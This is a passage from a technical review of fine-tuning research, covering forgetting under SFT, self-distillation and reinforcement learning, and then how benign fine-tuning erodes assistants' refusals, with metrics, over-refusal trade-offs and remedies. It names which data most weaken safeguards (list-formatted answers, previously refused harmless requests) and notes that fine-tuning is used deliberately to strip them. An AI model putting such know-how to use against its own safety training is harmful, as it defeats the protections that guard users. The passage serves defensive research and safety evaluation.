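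Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy data with a simulation in which bell curves stand for behaviours. SFT minimises KL(target ‖ model), which penalises the model for missing anything in the target. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model ‖ target), which penalises the model for producing anything outside the target. We might expect SFT to preserve more of the old behaviour, because its objective favours covering everything, and it did when the model was a single bell curve. When the overlap with the new behaviour had risen by 0.9, the overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under SFT's objective and 0.70 under reinforcement learning's.

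A real assistant has many behaviours, so the researchers repeated the simulation with two curves, one for old knowledge and a spare one that could move to the new task. SFT's objective now shifted weight away from the old curve and reduced the overlap by 0.12. The other objective moved the spare curve and left the old one almost unchanged. When the new task was much farther from the spare curve, both objectives caused forgetting. On-policy training should therefore help most when the model can already do something close to the new task.

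### On-policy training from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many tasks come only with demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for these tasks. It uses one model as both student and teacher:

1. The student receives a prompt x and writes an answer ŷ.
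2. The teacher receives the same prompt along with a demonstration c, and computes its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss, averaged over answers sampled from the student, is

L = Σₜ KL(π_teacher(· | x, c, ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁) ‖ π_student(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁))

The paper derives SDFT with the two models in the opposite order, but its experiments use this version because it worked better. After each step, the teacher's weights move a fraction α, typically 1% to 5%, of the way towards the student's. A frozen teacher gave worse results because it didn't benefit from what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable.

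In the earlier translation example, "petit" starts with a probability of 0.1. SFT raises its score with an initial strength of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and keeps raising it until the probability reaches 1. Suppose the teacher, which is given the full translation, assigns "petit" a probability of 0.7. SDFT then raises the score with an initial strength of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and stops when the probability reaches 0.7. If the student writes "chien" instead, the teacher continues from "Le chien", so the student also learns what to write after its own choice.

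This works only if the model can use a demonstration in its prompt well. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. The teacher was also closer to the starting model than an SFT model was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. SDFT did worse than SFT with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points with 7 billion and seven points with 14 billion, probably because larger models learn better from examples in a prompt.

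Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT learned new tasks better than SFT and forgot much less. When they trained models on facts about natural disasters in 2025, SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80% on questions that relied on these facts without mentioning them directly. They also trained a reasoning model on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT lowered the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its answers, while SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and preserved most of the answers' length.

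SDFT needed about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and took four times as long, because the student has to write an answer to every prompt. It can also teach the student to open with phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for a teacher that was given a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. SDFT did not work well for larger changes, such as teaching a model to reason before it answers.

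On-policy text doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a close relative of SDFT in which the teacher sees extra information such as feedback on an answer. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another. With a frozen teacher, SDPO reached 56.4% in mathematics after the first stage, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before any training. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

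When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, SDPO collapsed after the third stage. SDPO has a target for every token, so it can reinforce the teacher's mistakes and habits many times in one answer. A teacher that is updated towards the student then picks them up again. GRPO gives the whole answer one score, which provides less training signal per example but also gives such habits less chance to build up.

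### How learning a style can cause wrong answers

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how SFT can cause forgetting even when every demonstration is correct. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a demonstrator may always write the same one. SFT teaches the model this preference along with the answer, while a reward for correctness is the same for all three.

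In their simplified model, each prompt is a list of numbers x, there are two possible meanings, and the model can express each meaning in several styles. The score of an answer has a part for its meaning and a part for its style:

score = m · x + s · x

All answers with the same meaning share the weights m, while s differs between styles. The model gives the answer with the highest score. If the correct meaning scores 0.5 higher than the wrong one, but the best style score is 0.2 among correct answers and 0.9 among wrong ones, then the best wrong answer scores 0.2 higher overall. The model gives that answer even though it still scores the correct meaning higher.

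For the same prompt and weights, SFT and reinforcement learning change the meaning weights in the same direction. If the model starts without a style preference, reinforcement learning with exact gradients never creates one, but SFT does. The style weights multiply the prompt, so they also affect old prompts that resemble the average new one. Liang and colleagues proved that this causes errors on a task the model had learned perfectly if the new prompts have a non-zero average and the demonstrator's style preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other.

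In this model, the errors disappear if SFT continues long enough with small steps. When the researchers trained on a limited number of sampled prompts, reinforcement learning also caused some forgetting, but less than SFT did at every learning rate they tried.

The result shows that correct data can cause forgetting, but it doesn't measure how much of the forgetting in large language models comes from style. The simplified model gives one-token answers and processes prompts in a fixed way, while a real assistant starts with strong style preferences. A consistent style is also one of the main things developers want SFT to teach, so they often wouldn't want to remove it from the data.

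### The same comparisons with gentler settings

Joshi and colleagues repeated the comparisons with different SFT settings. The table shows their results with Qwen2.5 7B on the tool-use task from the SDFT paper. Scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
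| SFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| SDFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 |

The gentler SFT setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, or one of the 97 test questions, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier ability. Most of that difference came from following precise instructions, where the gentler setting scored 69.9% and the other SFT model 40.1%. A developer who looked only at tool use would have chosen the model that forgot more. Shenfeld and colleagues selected their SFT and SDFT runs this way, by validation score on the new task.

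Joshi and colleagues then repeated four of Chen and colleagues' experiments on Llama assistants. Each cell shows the point gain on the new task, followed by the point change in the average score on five other tests.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
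| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

The gentler settings removed at least four fifths of the forgetting in every case. On MMLU they also improved performance on the new task, so the original settings were worse for both learning and forgetting. GRPO still has an advantage on the smaller model, where it caused almost no forgetting, and it learned more than gentler SFT in two of the four comparisons.

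The original learning rate for the larger models is uncertain. Chen and colleagues' paper lists 5 × 10⁻⁶, but Joshi and colleagues took 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the published training script. The higher rate reproduced the severe forgetting. SFT at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with a batch size of 32 is the gentler setting in the table for Llama 3.1 8B on IFEval. The published SFT results may therefore come from a rate ten times higher than the one in the paper.

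When Qwen2.5 7B learned science questions and then tool use, lowering the learning rate and batch size for the second stage also let SFT preserve the science score and general ability about as well as SDFT. This is consistent with evidence that larger steps cause more feature drift, especially where the loss is sharp, but Joshi and colleagues did not test why their settings worked.

### Choosing by gain and retention together

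A search over settings needs a rule for choosing the best run. Joshi and colleagues add the change on the new task to the change in prior ability:

utility = (new task after − new task before) + (prior ability after − prior ability before)

To measure prior ability, they average scores across nine categories: code, following precise instructions, factuality, general knowledge, common sense, working out what pronouns refer to, mathematics, and two kinds of safety behaviour. They choose the run using validation questions and report its results on separate test questions, except in tool use, where they use the same 97 questions for both.

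They tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes for SFT on Qwen2.5 7B, 21 settings in all. SDFT had twice as many because they also tried two values of α. Each run lasted two epochs. The table shows results for the settings with the highest utility, in rounded points. The bar-exam task consists of multiple-choice questions from the exam for US lawyers.

| New task | Method | Gain | Drop in prior ability | Utility |
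|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| Science | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.8 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 21.3 |

SFT came within a point of SDFT on science and tool use but did clearly worse on the bar exam, where the model learned less and forgot nearly twice as much. Training on the bar-exam data lowered the model's mathematics score by about 19 points with SFT and about 2 with SDFT. SDFT kept its advantage on the bar exam with a 14-billion-parameter model. Many of the test questions are reworded training questions, so the gains partly measure recall.

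On the science task, the SFT run with the best science score gains 36.8 points and loses 8.5 points of prior ability, for a utility of 28.3. The run with the highest utility gains 34.6 points and loses 1.4, for a utility of 33.2. Choosing by science score alone therefore adds 2.2 points of gain but loses another 7.1 points of prior ability. With SDFT, the extra loss from choosing this way is smaller, at 3.2 points.

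The rule gives equal weight to a point on the new task and a point of average prior ability, which may not suit every project. A developer can adjust this by multiplying the change in prior ability by a weight. In the science example, the run with the best science score wins only if that weight is below 2.2 / 7.1, about 0.31. The average can also hide large changes. The science model with the highest SFT utility lost only 1.4 points on average, but lost 9 points on precise instructions and gained nearly 6 on code.

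The alternative is a fixed forgetting budget. The developer sets the largest acceptable drop, ε, and chooses the run with the highest gain among those that stay within it:

maximise the gain, subject to drop in prior ability ≤ ε

The table shows the gain in points for budgets of 2 and 3 points.

| New task | SFT, budget 2 | SDFT, budget 2 | SFT, budget 3 | SDFT, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
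| Tool use | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 18.5 |

A forgetting budget suits a product that must not fall below a certain standard, but a small change in the limit can have a large effect. On the bar exam, allowing one more point of forgetting raised SDFT's gain by almost 10 points but did not change SFT's. The runs just outside the budget are worth checking before settling on a limit.

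SDFT could also be trained at a wider range of learning rates without severe forgetting, so it is safer for a developer who can do only a few runs. Joshi and colleagues estimate that training with it costs about 1.9 times as much as SFT, somewhat less than Shenfeld and colleagues found. Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)* reports a similar pattern for LoRA on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which learned tool use and then science. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, SFT kept all of its tool-use score after the science stage, and SDFT kept 94% of its own. At 10⁻³, SFT's score fell from 69.1% to 8.25% and SDFT's from 67.0% to 35.1%.

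Such a drop doesn't always mean the model has lost a skill. In another SFT run, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the model scored only 8.25% on tool use right after training on it, then 65.0% after training on science. Science questions are unlikely to have taught it to use tools, so it probably had the skill already but gave answers in a form the scoring program didn't accept.

### Fewer tests and fewer runs

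Testing nine categories for each of 21 settings takes a lot of computing. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the categories rose and fell together, so a few might be enough for choosing a run. They tried all 84 sets of three on the science task, and 23 led to the same choices as the full suite for both SFT and SDFT. From these they picked general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH) and refusal of harmful requests (WildGuardTest). These three also led to the same choices as the full suite on tool use and the bar exam.

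Of the 23 sets, 12 led to the same choices as the full suite in every case, and the worst lost less than 1.4 points of utility on any task, so the result wasn't just luck. A good set should include tests in which the model writes a full answer. At the highest learning rate, scores on such tests fell by about 20 to 49 points, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by only 3 to 8. Three tests may be enough to choose between runs, but the chosen model still needs testing on the full suite, because a small set can miss damage to a particular ability.

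The other saving comes from testing fewer settings. The search uses the fact that forgetting usually increases with the learning rate:

1. Start with the smallest batch size, 16, and the middle learning rate on the list.
2. If prior ability drops by more than 2 points, try the middle of the lower rates. Otherwise, try the middle of the higher ones. Continue until no rates remain to try.
3. Take the run with the highest utility and test its learning rate with the next larger batch size. If utility improves, repeat the search at that batch size. Otherwise, stop.

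With the seven rates in the study, the first run uses 3 × 10⁻⁵. If prior ability drops by 1.4 points, the second run uses 5 × 10⁻⁵. The third then uses either 4 × 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴, depending on the second run's result. The fourth run tests the larger batch.

Joshi and colleagues applied the search to results they already had. It needed four runs per task instead of 21, and found the best SFT setting for science and tool use. On the bar exam, it chose a setting with utility 2.72 points below the best. It missed the best setting because that setting reduced prior ability by 9.9 points, and the search moves to lower learning rates whenever the drop exceeds 2 points. If a task seems to require some forgetting, a developer should therefore also try one or two higher rates.

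The search still requires tests of prior ability after every run. A warning sign during training would save compute, because the developer could stop a bad run early. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of how far the weights had moved, along with the loss on the new task. None of these clearly separated the runs with severe forgetting from the others. They did not report KL divergence on new-task prompts. It would be easy to add, but the evidence from other studies is mixed, so it could prompt more tests but not replace them.

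Training longer at a low rate did not remove the trade-off either. In Joshi and colleagues' science runs, a third epoch at a low rate improved results slightly with little extra forgetting, but the gain was still smaller than that from two epochs at higher rates. Smaller batches were more useful. At rates too low to cause severe forgetting, models trained with a batch size of 16 usually learned the new task at least as well as those trained with larger batches.

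### What the dispute leaves unsettled

Joshi and colleagues show that SFT can learn some tasks with little forgetting, but their results do not rule out an advantage for on-policy data. SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam, and GRPO preserved more of the model's existing abilities on the smallest Llama model. They compared SFT with GRPO only on Llama models and did not fully search the settings for either method.

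Their criticism applies less directly to *RL's Razor*, which compared many settings and looked at the best trade-offs for each method. But its lowest SFT learning rate for language models was 10⁻⁵. In medical experiments with a Qwen model of the same size and generation, Lin and colleagues found severe forgetting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and much less at 10⁻⁶. The language-model runs in *RL's Razor* may therefore have missed the SFT settings that learn the task with the least forgetting. Repeating those runs at lower rates, with enough steps to learn the task, would show how much of the gap between SFT and RL remains.

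The reason for SDFT's advantage over SFT is also unclear, because the methods differ in two ways. In SDFT, the student trains on its own answers, and its targets are a teacher's probabilities instead of a single correct token. Shenfeld and colleagues tried to separate the two differences by training on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, which improved on ordinary SFT but did worse than SDFT on tool use. But they selected runs by new-task score, so the comparison doesn't show which difference protects prior ability. To find out, researchers would need to train on the teacher's probabilities with and without the student's own answers, and tune both versions for new-task score and prior ability.

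## Loss of safety behaviour after fine-tuning

A base model has few refusals to lose, because it continues a dangerous request as it would any other text. To make it refuse, a developer has to include refusals in the instruction data, and most developers later strengthen this behaviour with preference training or reinforcement learning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) recount in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that Bianchi and colleagues made the original LLaMA safer by mixing refusals into the Alpaca data.

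Fine-tuning an assistant that already refuses harmful requests can weaken that behaviour, even if the new data has nothing to do with refusals. Most of the research described here concerns benign fine-tuning, in which the data contains nothing harmful. People can also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards deliberately, so developers who release a model's weights can't rely on its refusals to last.

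### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

The usual test sends the model K harmful requests and counts the unsafe responses:

harmful-compliance rate = (1/K) Σᵢ S(response to request i)

S is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 otherwise. Many papers call the average of S the attack success rate. It depends heavily on how researchers decide what is unsafe. The simplest method looks for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every response without one as unsafe, including nonsense and vague evasions. A stricter method has a language model rate how harmful each response is from 1 to 5 and counts only the 5s as unsafe.

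The two methods can disagree widely. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat on all of Alpaca and measured a rate of 43.6% by keywords and 34.6% by the stricter method. In one experiment from *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 94% of responses contained no refusal phrase, but their average harm rating was only 2.47 out of 5. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the change within one paper is more informative. Small test sets also add noise. With 330 requests, a measured rate of 16% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

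A model that refuses everything has a harmful-compliance rate of zero, so developers also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests the model refuses. Suppose a product receives 100 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Model A complies with 2 of the harmful requests (2%) and refuses 600 of the harmless ones (30%), while model B complies with 5 (5%) and refuses 60 (3%). Which model is better depends on how serious the harm is, but A would always look better if developers measured only harmful compliance. Knowledge tests such as MMLU don't measure over-refusal well, because they contain few questions a model is likely to refuse.

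### Early results with benign data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two assistants for one epoch on common instruction datasets, then tested them on 330 requests from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated how harmful each response was, and only responses with the highest rating counted as harmful.

| Model | Training data | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|
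| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0 | 18.8 |

The Llama runs used Meta's recommended settings, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128. Raising the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and using smaller batches generally weakened safety behaviour further. In every test, the loss was greater in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others, so an overall figure can obscure a serious weakness in one category.

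Luxi He and colleagues studied which benign examples most weaken a model's safety behaviour. They ranked examples by how closely their effect on the model resembled that of known harmful data, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on separate sets of 100 examples. Before this fine-tuning, the model complied with none of the harmful test requests.

| 100 training examples | Harmful compliance, % |
|---|---|
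| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0 |
| Alpaca requests for lists | 39.4 |
| Random GSM8K problems (school mathematics) | 41.0 |
| Alpaca mathematics and unit conversions | 56.3 |
| Alpaca examples most similar to harmful data | 71.0 |

Format seems to explain part of this. When He and colleagues rewrote the responses to the random examples as lists, compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Answers that open with "1." or a calculation train the model to start answering immediately, which leaves no room for a refusal. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points for GSM8K, so the order of the table's middle rows is uncertain.

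The same ranking can help a developer choose safer data. Fine-tuning on the 100 GSM8K problems least similar to harmful data led to 19.4% compliance, less than half the rate for random problems. The model's mathematics score was only about two points lower.

### Tests on newer assistants

The models in those experiments are old, but newer ones can also stop refusing harmful requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on Alpaca examples for five epochs in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. The table shows harmful compliance and MMLU scores, both in per cent.

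| Model and method | Compliance: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full fine-tuning | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

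Guo and colleagues emphasise that safety collapsed while general ability declined only mildly. That describes Qwen after 100 examples fairly well, but not Llama, which lost 13.6 points on MMLU after 100 examples and scored close to the 25% expected from guessing after 5,000. Their learning rate for full fine-tuning was 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same rate that caused severe forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments with this model. The result is strong evidence that harsh training settings can destroy refusals within about 25 steps, but much weaker evidence of what 100 ordinary examples do at a lower learning rate.

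Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data caused almost no loss of safety behaviour. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on 1,000 Alpaca examples. The average harm ratings on a standard set of harmful requests were then 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00, where 1 is a clear refusal. The closely matched comparisons in their paper used LoRA, which may explain much of the difference from the results of Guo and colleagues, who used full fine-tuning.

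Other benign data did far more harm. When the training set included many harmless requests that the assistant initially refused, paired with ordinary helpful answers, the ratings rose to 2.56, 2.82 and 2.08. An automated content filter flagged none of these examples. The resulting Llama 3.1 model refused 3.5% of everyday instructions, compared with 3.0% before training, so a developer who tested only everyday use would have missed the harm.

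Fine-tuning with LoRA on ordinary task data can also weaken refusals. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K and found that it complied with 34–39% of harmful requests across three sets. Gemma 2 2B complied with 39–46%. Training the Llama model on medical questions or general instructions had similar effects. These rates are much higher than the 2.4% Guo and colleagues reported for LoRA, but closer to the 44.8% they reported after 5,000 examples, so the amount of training probably matters as well as the method.

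The GSM8K scores should be treated with some caution because Asif and Amiri define exact match as a stricter measure than accuracy, yet the exact-match scores are higher in every row. The safety rates come from a separate evaluation and broadly agree with He and colleagues' result for the same dataset, but an independent repeat would be useful.

### Why refusals are fragile

He and colleagues explain the damage by the direction of the training steps. If g(z) is the gradient for a benign example z and g(h) the gradient for a harmful answer h, one small step on z changes the loss on h by about

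change in loss on h ≈ −η g(z) · g(h)

where η is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and a step on the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more likely. List examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.05 to harmful data, and random examples had −0.04.

Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients ranked as least harmful. Compliance still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. The direction of the gradients therefore affects how much safety the model loses, but avoiding the worst examples doesn't prevent the loss, at least at that learning rate.

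Wang and colleagues focus instead on how the model would have responded before training. If an assistant would refuse a request that the training data answers, SFT trains it to comply rather than refuse. The model may learn this only for similar harmless requests, or it may become less likely to refuse anything. To test this, they compared training on four versions of the same 100 harmless requests, with identical answers. Before training, the assistant refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. After training, the harm ratings were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively.

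This is a clear dose–response relationship, although it comes from a single run per version. Refusal doesn't explain all of the harm, however. Llama 3.1 refused only 2% of the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected as most damaging, yet training on them still raised the harm rating to 1.59. The refusal effect also depends on the data. The model sometimes learned to ignore a superficial feature of the requests, and its behaviour on harmful requests then barely changed.

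The finding matters for developers who want to reduce over-refusal, because the obvious training data is good answers to harmless requests that the assistant wrongly refuses. One dataset of roughly this kind did less damage than Wang and colleagues' main set, but developers should still include refusals of truly harmful requests and test the model's safety after training.

Guo and colleagues argue that the model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. They read out token scores from each layer and found that scores for refusal words still rose through the network, but scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose higher. They also measured how sharply the loss on refusals responds to small changes in the weights. In part of the last layer, this sharpness grew 11.2-fold after 100 examples, compared with 1.2-fold for the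 loss on science questions.

Another test is less convincing. Copying the last layer's activations from the original model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But those activations almost completely determine the first token's scores, so the restored share would be high wherever in the network the damage arose.

Asif and Amiri reach a partly different conclusion. They identified a small set of activation directions linked to refusal and found that fine-tuning moved and distorted them, which suggests that it damages the internal structure itself. However, their main evidence comes from training on ten harmful examples, and benign data may have different effects.

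Recovery tests give some support to the view that safety knowledge survives fine-tuning. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0% after training on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Refusal is also easy to teach from scratch, so fast recovery alone doesn't prove that the model had kept it. Forcing answers to begin with an apology, without any training, cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. This is useful as a test of the explanation but not as a remedy, because an apology would probably push the model to refuse harmless requests too. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also argues that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour within the weights instead of erasing it.

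Fine-tuning may remove refusals so easily because they depend heavily on their first few tokens. Suppose a model starts with a refusal with probability 0.9 and with an answer with probability 0.1. If training shifts the difference between the two logits by 2.5 towards answering, the probability of refusing falls to about 0.42, and a model that always picks the most likely token will now answer. Most refusals begin in the same few ways, so one shift can overturn many of them at once. Answers to knowledge questions have no common opening that training could change in this way.

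### Gentler training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety damage from fine-tuning on benign data. When they added random noise to the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat, refusals disappeared well before general usefulness did. Large training steps should therefore be especially dangerous for safety. *AsFT* describes this fragility as a "narrow safety basin" in the space of possible weights.

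Kim and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of epochs for full fine-tuning on Dolly. The best combination lowered compliance with harmful requests, measured by keyword matching, from 16.0% to 4.6%, and raised the score for following instructions from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, compliance fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the instruction score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67. At a low learning rate, training for more epochs made the model safer, so the safety gain didn't come simply from the model learning less.

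Tuning lowered scores on a test with complicated but harmless prompts, the closest the study came to measuring over-refusal. The Dolly model scored 80.5% with ordinary settings and 74.8% with the tuned ones. For Qwen2.5 3B, tuning cut compliance from 63.5% to 13.3% but also lowered the harmless-prompt score from 88.6% to 80.0%. Tuned models also remained vulnerable to disguised requests. The Llama model still complied with 48.9% of them, compared with 57.5% before tuning.

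Larger batches helped in these experiments and in those of Qi and colleagues. Joshi and colleagues preserved general abilities with smaller batches, but they also lowered the learning rate, so the results are compatible.

Kim and colleagues also averaged the weights during training:

average ← m × average + (1 − m) × current weights

With m = 0.25, this lowered compliance on Dolly to 2.7%, with an instruction score of 4.33 and almost no loss on harmless prompts (80.0%). They say it works by keeping part of the original model. But under the printed formula, the original weights' share of the average falls below one in a million after ten steps, so the explanation or the formula must be incomplete. The method takes little extra computation and is worth trying, but a developer should check what the published code does.

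The choice of data can matter more than any of these settings. Without special tuning, fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations, left compliance with harmful requests at 0%, and using 50,000 examples raised it only to 0.19%. Kim and colleagues could not fully explain why ORCA was so much safer than Dolly and Alpaca.

### Safety examples in the mix

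Mixing refusals into the new data is a form of replay aimed at one behaviour. Qi and colleagues added safety examples to Alpaca when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. Compliance with harmful requests was 31.8% without these examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more than 250 brought no clear benefit. All of these rates are far above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. The added examples taught refusal through SFT alone, while the original model had also learned it through reinforcement learning.

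The method worked better in Kim and colleagues' tests on Llama 2. When the model was fine-tuned on Dolly, ordinary replay of safety examples lowered compliance with harmful requests from 16.0% to 4.8%, and the instruction score fell slightly, from 4.46 to 4.30. A stricter method, A-GEM, changes any training step that would raise the loss on stored safety examples. It cut compliance to 0.6%, but the instruction score fell to 3.81 and the harmless-prompt score dropped from 80.5% to 67.6%. A developer who measured only compliance with harmful requests would have chosen A-GEM and got a much less useful assistant.

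A short safety stage after fine-tuning, as in Guo and colleagues' recovery tests, needs very little data. In those tests, it left knowledge scores mostly unchanged, although one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Since a few dozen refusals can change behaviour so quickly, they could also teach the model to refuse too much. Including harmless requests on sensitive subjects, with full answers, in the safety data should reduce that risk.

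A model can have a low average loss on safety examples and still fail on some of them. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore limits how often fine-tuning makes the model less safe, instead of adding an average safety loss to the training objective. It reports fewer such failures and better performance on the new task than standard weighted methods.

### A different system prompt in use

In 2024, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no safety data. They recommend fine-tuning without a safety-focused system prompt and adding one when the model is in use. In their tests, which included GSM8K, this greatly reduced the rise in unsafe answers. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning partly ties the new behaviour to the prompt format used in training, so a different prompt brings back more of the model's earlier behaviour.

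The same mechanism can weaken performance on the new task, because the model was not trained on that task with the system prompt it will receive in use. The method also departs from the usual rule that training and serving formats should match. A developer who tries it should change only the wording of the system prompt, leave the template's special tokens alone, and measure task accuracy, compliance with harmful requests and over-refusal with the final prompt.

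### Constrained updates

LoRA is the simplest constraint. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it kept Llama's compliance at 2.4% after 100 examples but did not keep it that low after 5,000. They also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which is related to the SAM method that makes pretrained models more robust. ASAM helped much less, with compliance of 63.3% for Llama and 32.7% for Qwen after 100 examples.

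Asif and Amiri's method, RefusalGuard, restricts what the model may change inside. It freezes the weights and trains small edits to the activations h. Before training, it finds the directions linked to refusal in the original assistant. It then penalises the part of each edit that lies along them:

L = L_task + λ Σ ‖P(h_edited − h)‖²

P is a projection that keeps only the refusal-related part of the edit. If an edit has length 5, with a component of 3 along the refusal directions and a component of 4 at right angles to them, the penalty applies only to the first component, and the second can be used for the new task without penalty.

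After training on GSM8K, this method held compliance to 3.5–5% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 34–39% for LoRA, and to 5–7% for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 39–46%. Accuracy was lower than with LoRA by 1.7 points for Llama and 3.7 points for Gemma. In a separate test, raising the penalty strength λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered compliance from 12% to 7% and usefulness from 77.2% to 74.9%. The GSM8K accuracy figures have the inconsistency described above, and the safety measures do not include over-refusal, which a penalty that protects refusal directions might preserve or even strengthen.

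| Remedy | Model and new data | Harmful compliance, % | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned settings (Kim and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 16.0 → 4.6 | 5.7 points on harmless prompts |
| Weight averaging (Kim and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 16.0 → 2.7 | 0.13 of 10 on instructions, 0.5 points on harmless prompts |
| 500 safety examples (Qi and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 31.8 → 19.7 | Not measured |
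| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning (Guo and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 71.2 → 44.8 | None on MMLU, where LoRA scored higher |
| RefusalGuard instead of LoRA (Asif and Amiri) | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 34–39 → 3.5–5 | 1.7 points of accuracy on the new task |

Whether some loss of safety or capability is unavoidable remains an open question. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on this trade-off. The limits depend on how similar the safety data is to the original safety training data, how much its contexts overlap with those of the new task, and the shape of the loss function. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with such limits, since they show that common settings are far from the best possible trade-off and can be improved before any limit applies.

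### Emergent misalignment

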